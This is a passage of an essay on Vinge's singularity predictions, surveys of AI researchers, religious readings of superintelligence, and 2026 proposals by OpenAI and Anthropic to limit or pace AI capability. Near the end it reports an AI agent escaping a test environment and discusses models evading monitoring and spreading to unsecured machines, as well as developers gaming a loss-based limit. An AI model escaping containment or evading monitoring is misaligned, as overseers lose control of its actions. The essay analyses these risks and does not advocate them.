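His 2007 talk gave the most detailed account of failure. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", people never learn to write the software a mind requires. Projects that try to use the new hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. For example, a bug in an automatic air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers then lose interest in faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails without reaching a physical barrier.

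Vinge added that the world in this scenario would still have "some very large data bases", but no software that could properly exploit them. A machine could absorb them all and be no closer to superintelligence. He imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

Most of these signs have not appeared. Individual processors did stop getting much faster around 2005, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors in parallel, and neural networks run very well on this hardware. Vinge also expected that software engineers would still write the software if the singularity failed to happen, but AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

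In the talk, Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. That condition weakens the claim that "if it can happen, it will", because a nuclear war could prevent a singularity that was otherwise possible. He thought people had paid too little attention to how close they came to such a war between 1970 and 1990. If there was no singularity, he thought civilisation was much more likely to collapse and recover repeatedly than to have a long golden age.

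### Who believes it

AI researchers are divided about an intelligence explosion. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see the newest models first, but people who expect an explosion may also be more likely to work there.

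In a much larger survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers. Some of them assessed the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and about half thought it at least as likely to be right as wrong. In a similar survey in 2016, 29 percent considered the argument likely or quite likely to be right, 21 percent put the chances at about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely. Opinion might have changed with the progress of the past three years, but the researchers were not treating an intelligence explosion as inevitable. Neither survey included a question about whether one system would absorb the others.

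Some scholars of religion think the belief has sources besides evidence. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared the work of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, the present world is deeply flawed, a complete transformation is coming soon, and people will escape their mortal bodies to live in a better place. Müller also found "clear religious undertones" in discussions of superintelligence, which include all-knowing beings and promises of immortality.

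Vinge imagined a universe filled with "benevolent gods", and quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Brown's computer announces that it is God, and human minds fuse with Asimov's computer at the end of time. The idea of the global brain also owes much to Teilhard de Chardin, a priest. In 2004 the novelist Bruce Sterling gave a talk that treated the singularity both as a real threat and, in the words of Long Now (2004), as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment".

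The comparison with apocalyptic writing might explain why the outcome can feel certain. Apocalyptic writers generally present the end as already decided, leaving open only when it will come and who will be ready. A single mind that absorbs all the others also makes a more satisfying ending than many systems that continue to trade and come into conflict.

But the origin of a belief does not show that it is false. The astronomer Johannes Kepler looked for laws of planetary motion partly because he thought they would reveal God's design, and the laws he found were correct. Vinge's argument from competition depends on whether people can restrain themselves, whatever first drew him to the subject. The religious reading is more relevant when someone cites the number of believers as evidence, because an appealing story will attract believers whether or not it is true. Doubt can be weak evidence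 for the same reason, if people reject superintelligence because they like to think of human minds as special.

Müller accepted that the fear of a singularity might be a story based on human anxieties, and that its assumptions about intelligence had not been examined enough. He still thought the subject worth discussing, because even a very unlikely event deserves attention if its effects would be large enough.

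### The record of forecasts

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his wording allowed for that. A probability of 60 percent, for example, would have left a 40 percent chance that nobody would. The failed prediction counts against his timing more than against his argument for an intelligence explosion, which did not depend on a date.

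Vinge quoted the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. To avoid being accused of the same vagueness, he gave definite dates for the arrival of superintelligence, 2005 to 2030. In his essay's abstract, he made a bolder prediction, that the technological means to create superintelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023.

Vinge's window still has four years left. Despite its successes in mathematics and programming, AI still fails at many tasks that a skilled person can complete in an afternoon, so it does not yet outperform people at nearly everything. Vinge could still be right, and his forecast already looks much better than it did in 2007, when he was giving talks about how it might fail.

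Other forecasts have changed so much that they are a poor basis for certainty in either direction. The researcher in the 2012 interview gave a 10 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2017, 50 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2062, but admitted halving and doubling these estimates within a few minutes. In the 2023 survey, researchers as a group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

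None of these forecasts gave a date for absorption. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, that will confirm Vinge's timing but not show that one system will absorb the rest.

### What developers say about choice

The companies closest to building superhuman AI now say that people can choose whether it arrives, or at least how fast. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "deliberate choices" about the kind of world people want. The proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

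Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they mean it, they think people could stop, and so they disagree with Vinge. They also argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is Vinge's point about competition. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

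The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is fair as the proposal stands, although companies could hardly negotiate shared limits if the first to suggest the idea had already fixed every detail.

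OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

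Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between Altman's and Vinge's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risks depend on what developers and societies do. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed slowing down instead, with legal limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the delay.

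Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two leading companies have therefore accepted delays that might help their rivals, so competition does not override every other consideration. The delays were short, but they show that people can change how fast companies move toward the goal. Neither company gave up the goal itself, as Vinge's argument would predict.

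Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races ahead to set a good example on safety also encourages others to race. If so, the competition that supposedly makes superintelligence inevitable comes partly from companies that want to make it safe. Those companies would put less pressure on the others if they slowed down.

Kaplan replied to OpenAI on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The first of his three objections to basing a limit on loss, from which perplexity is calculated, was that loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

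Kaplan also warned that a developer could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the measured loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. If the limit restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought was more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic was also concerned that companies could use the time gained by a limit to find better ways to train models.

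Kaplan suggested also tracking models' overall abilities after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A limit based on these measures would be harder to avoid than one based on loss alone, but it wouldn't directly restrict how many computers a system can use or whose they are. A model below every limit could still spread to other people's unsecured machines, and a far more capable one might never leave its owner's data centre.
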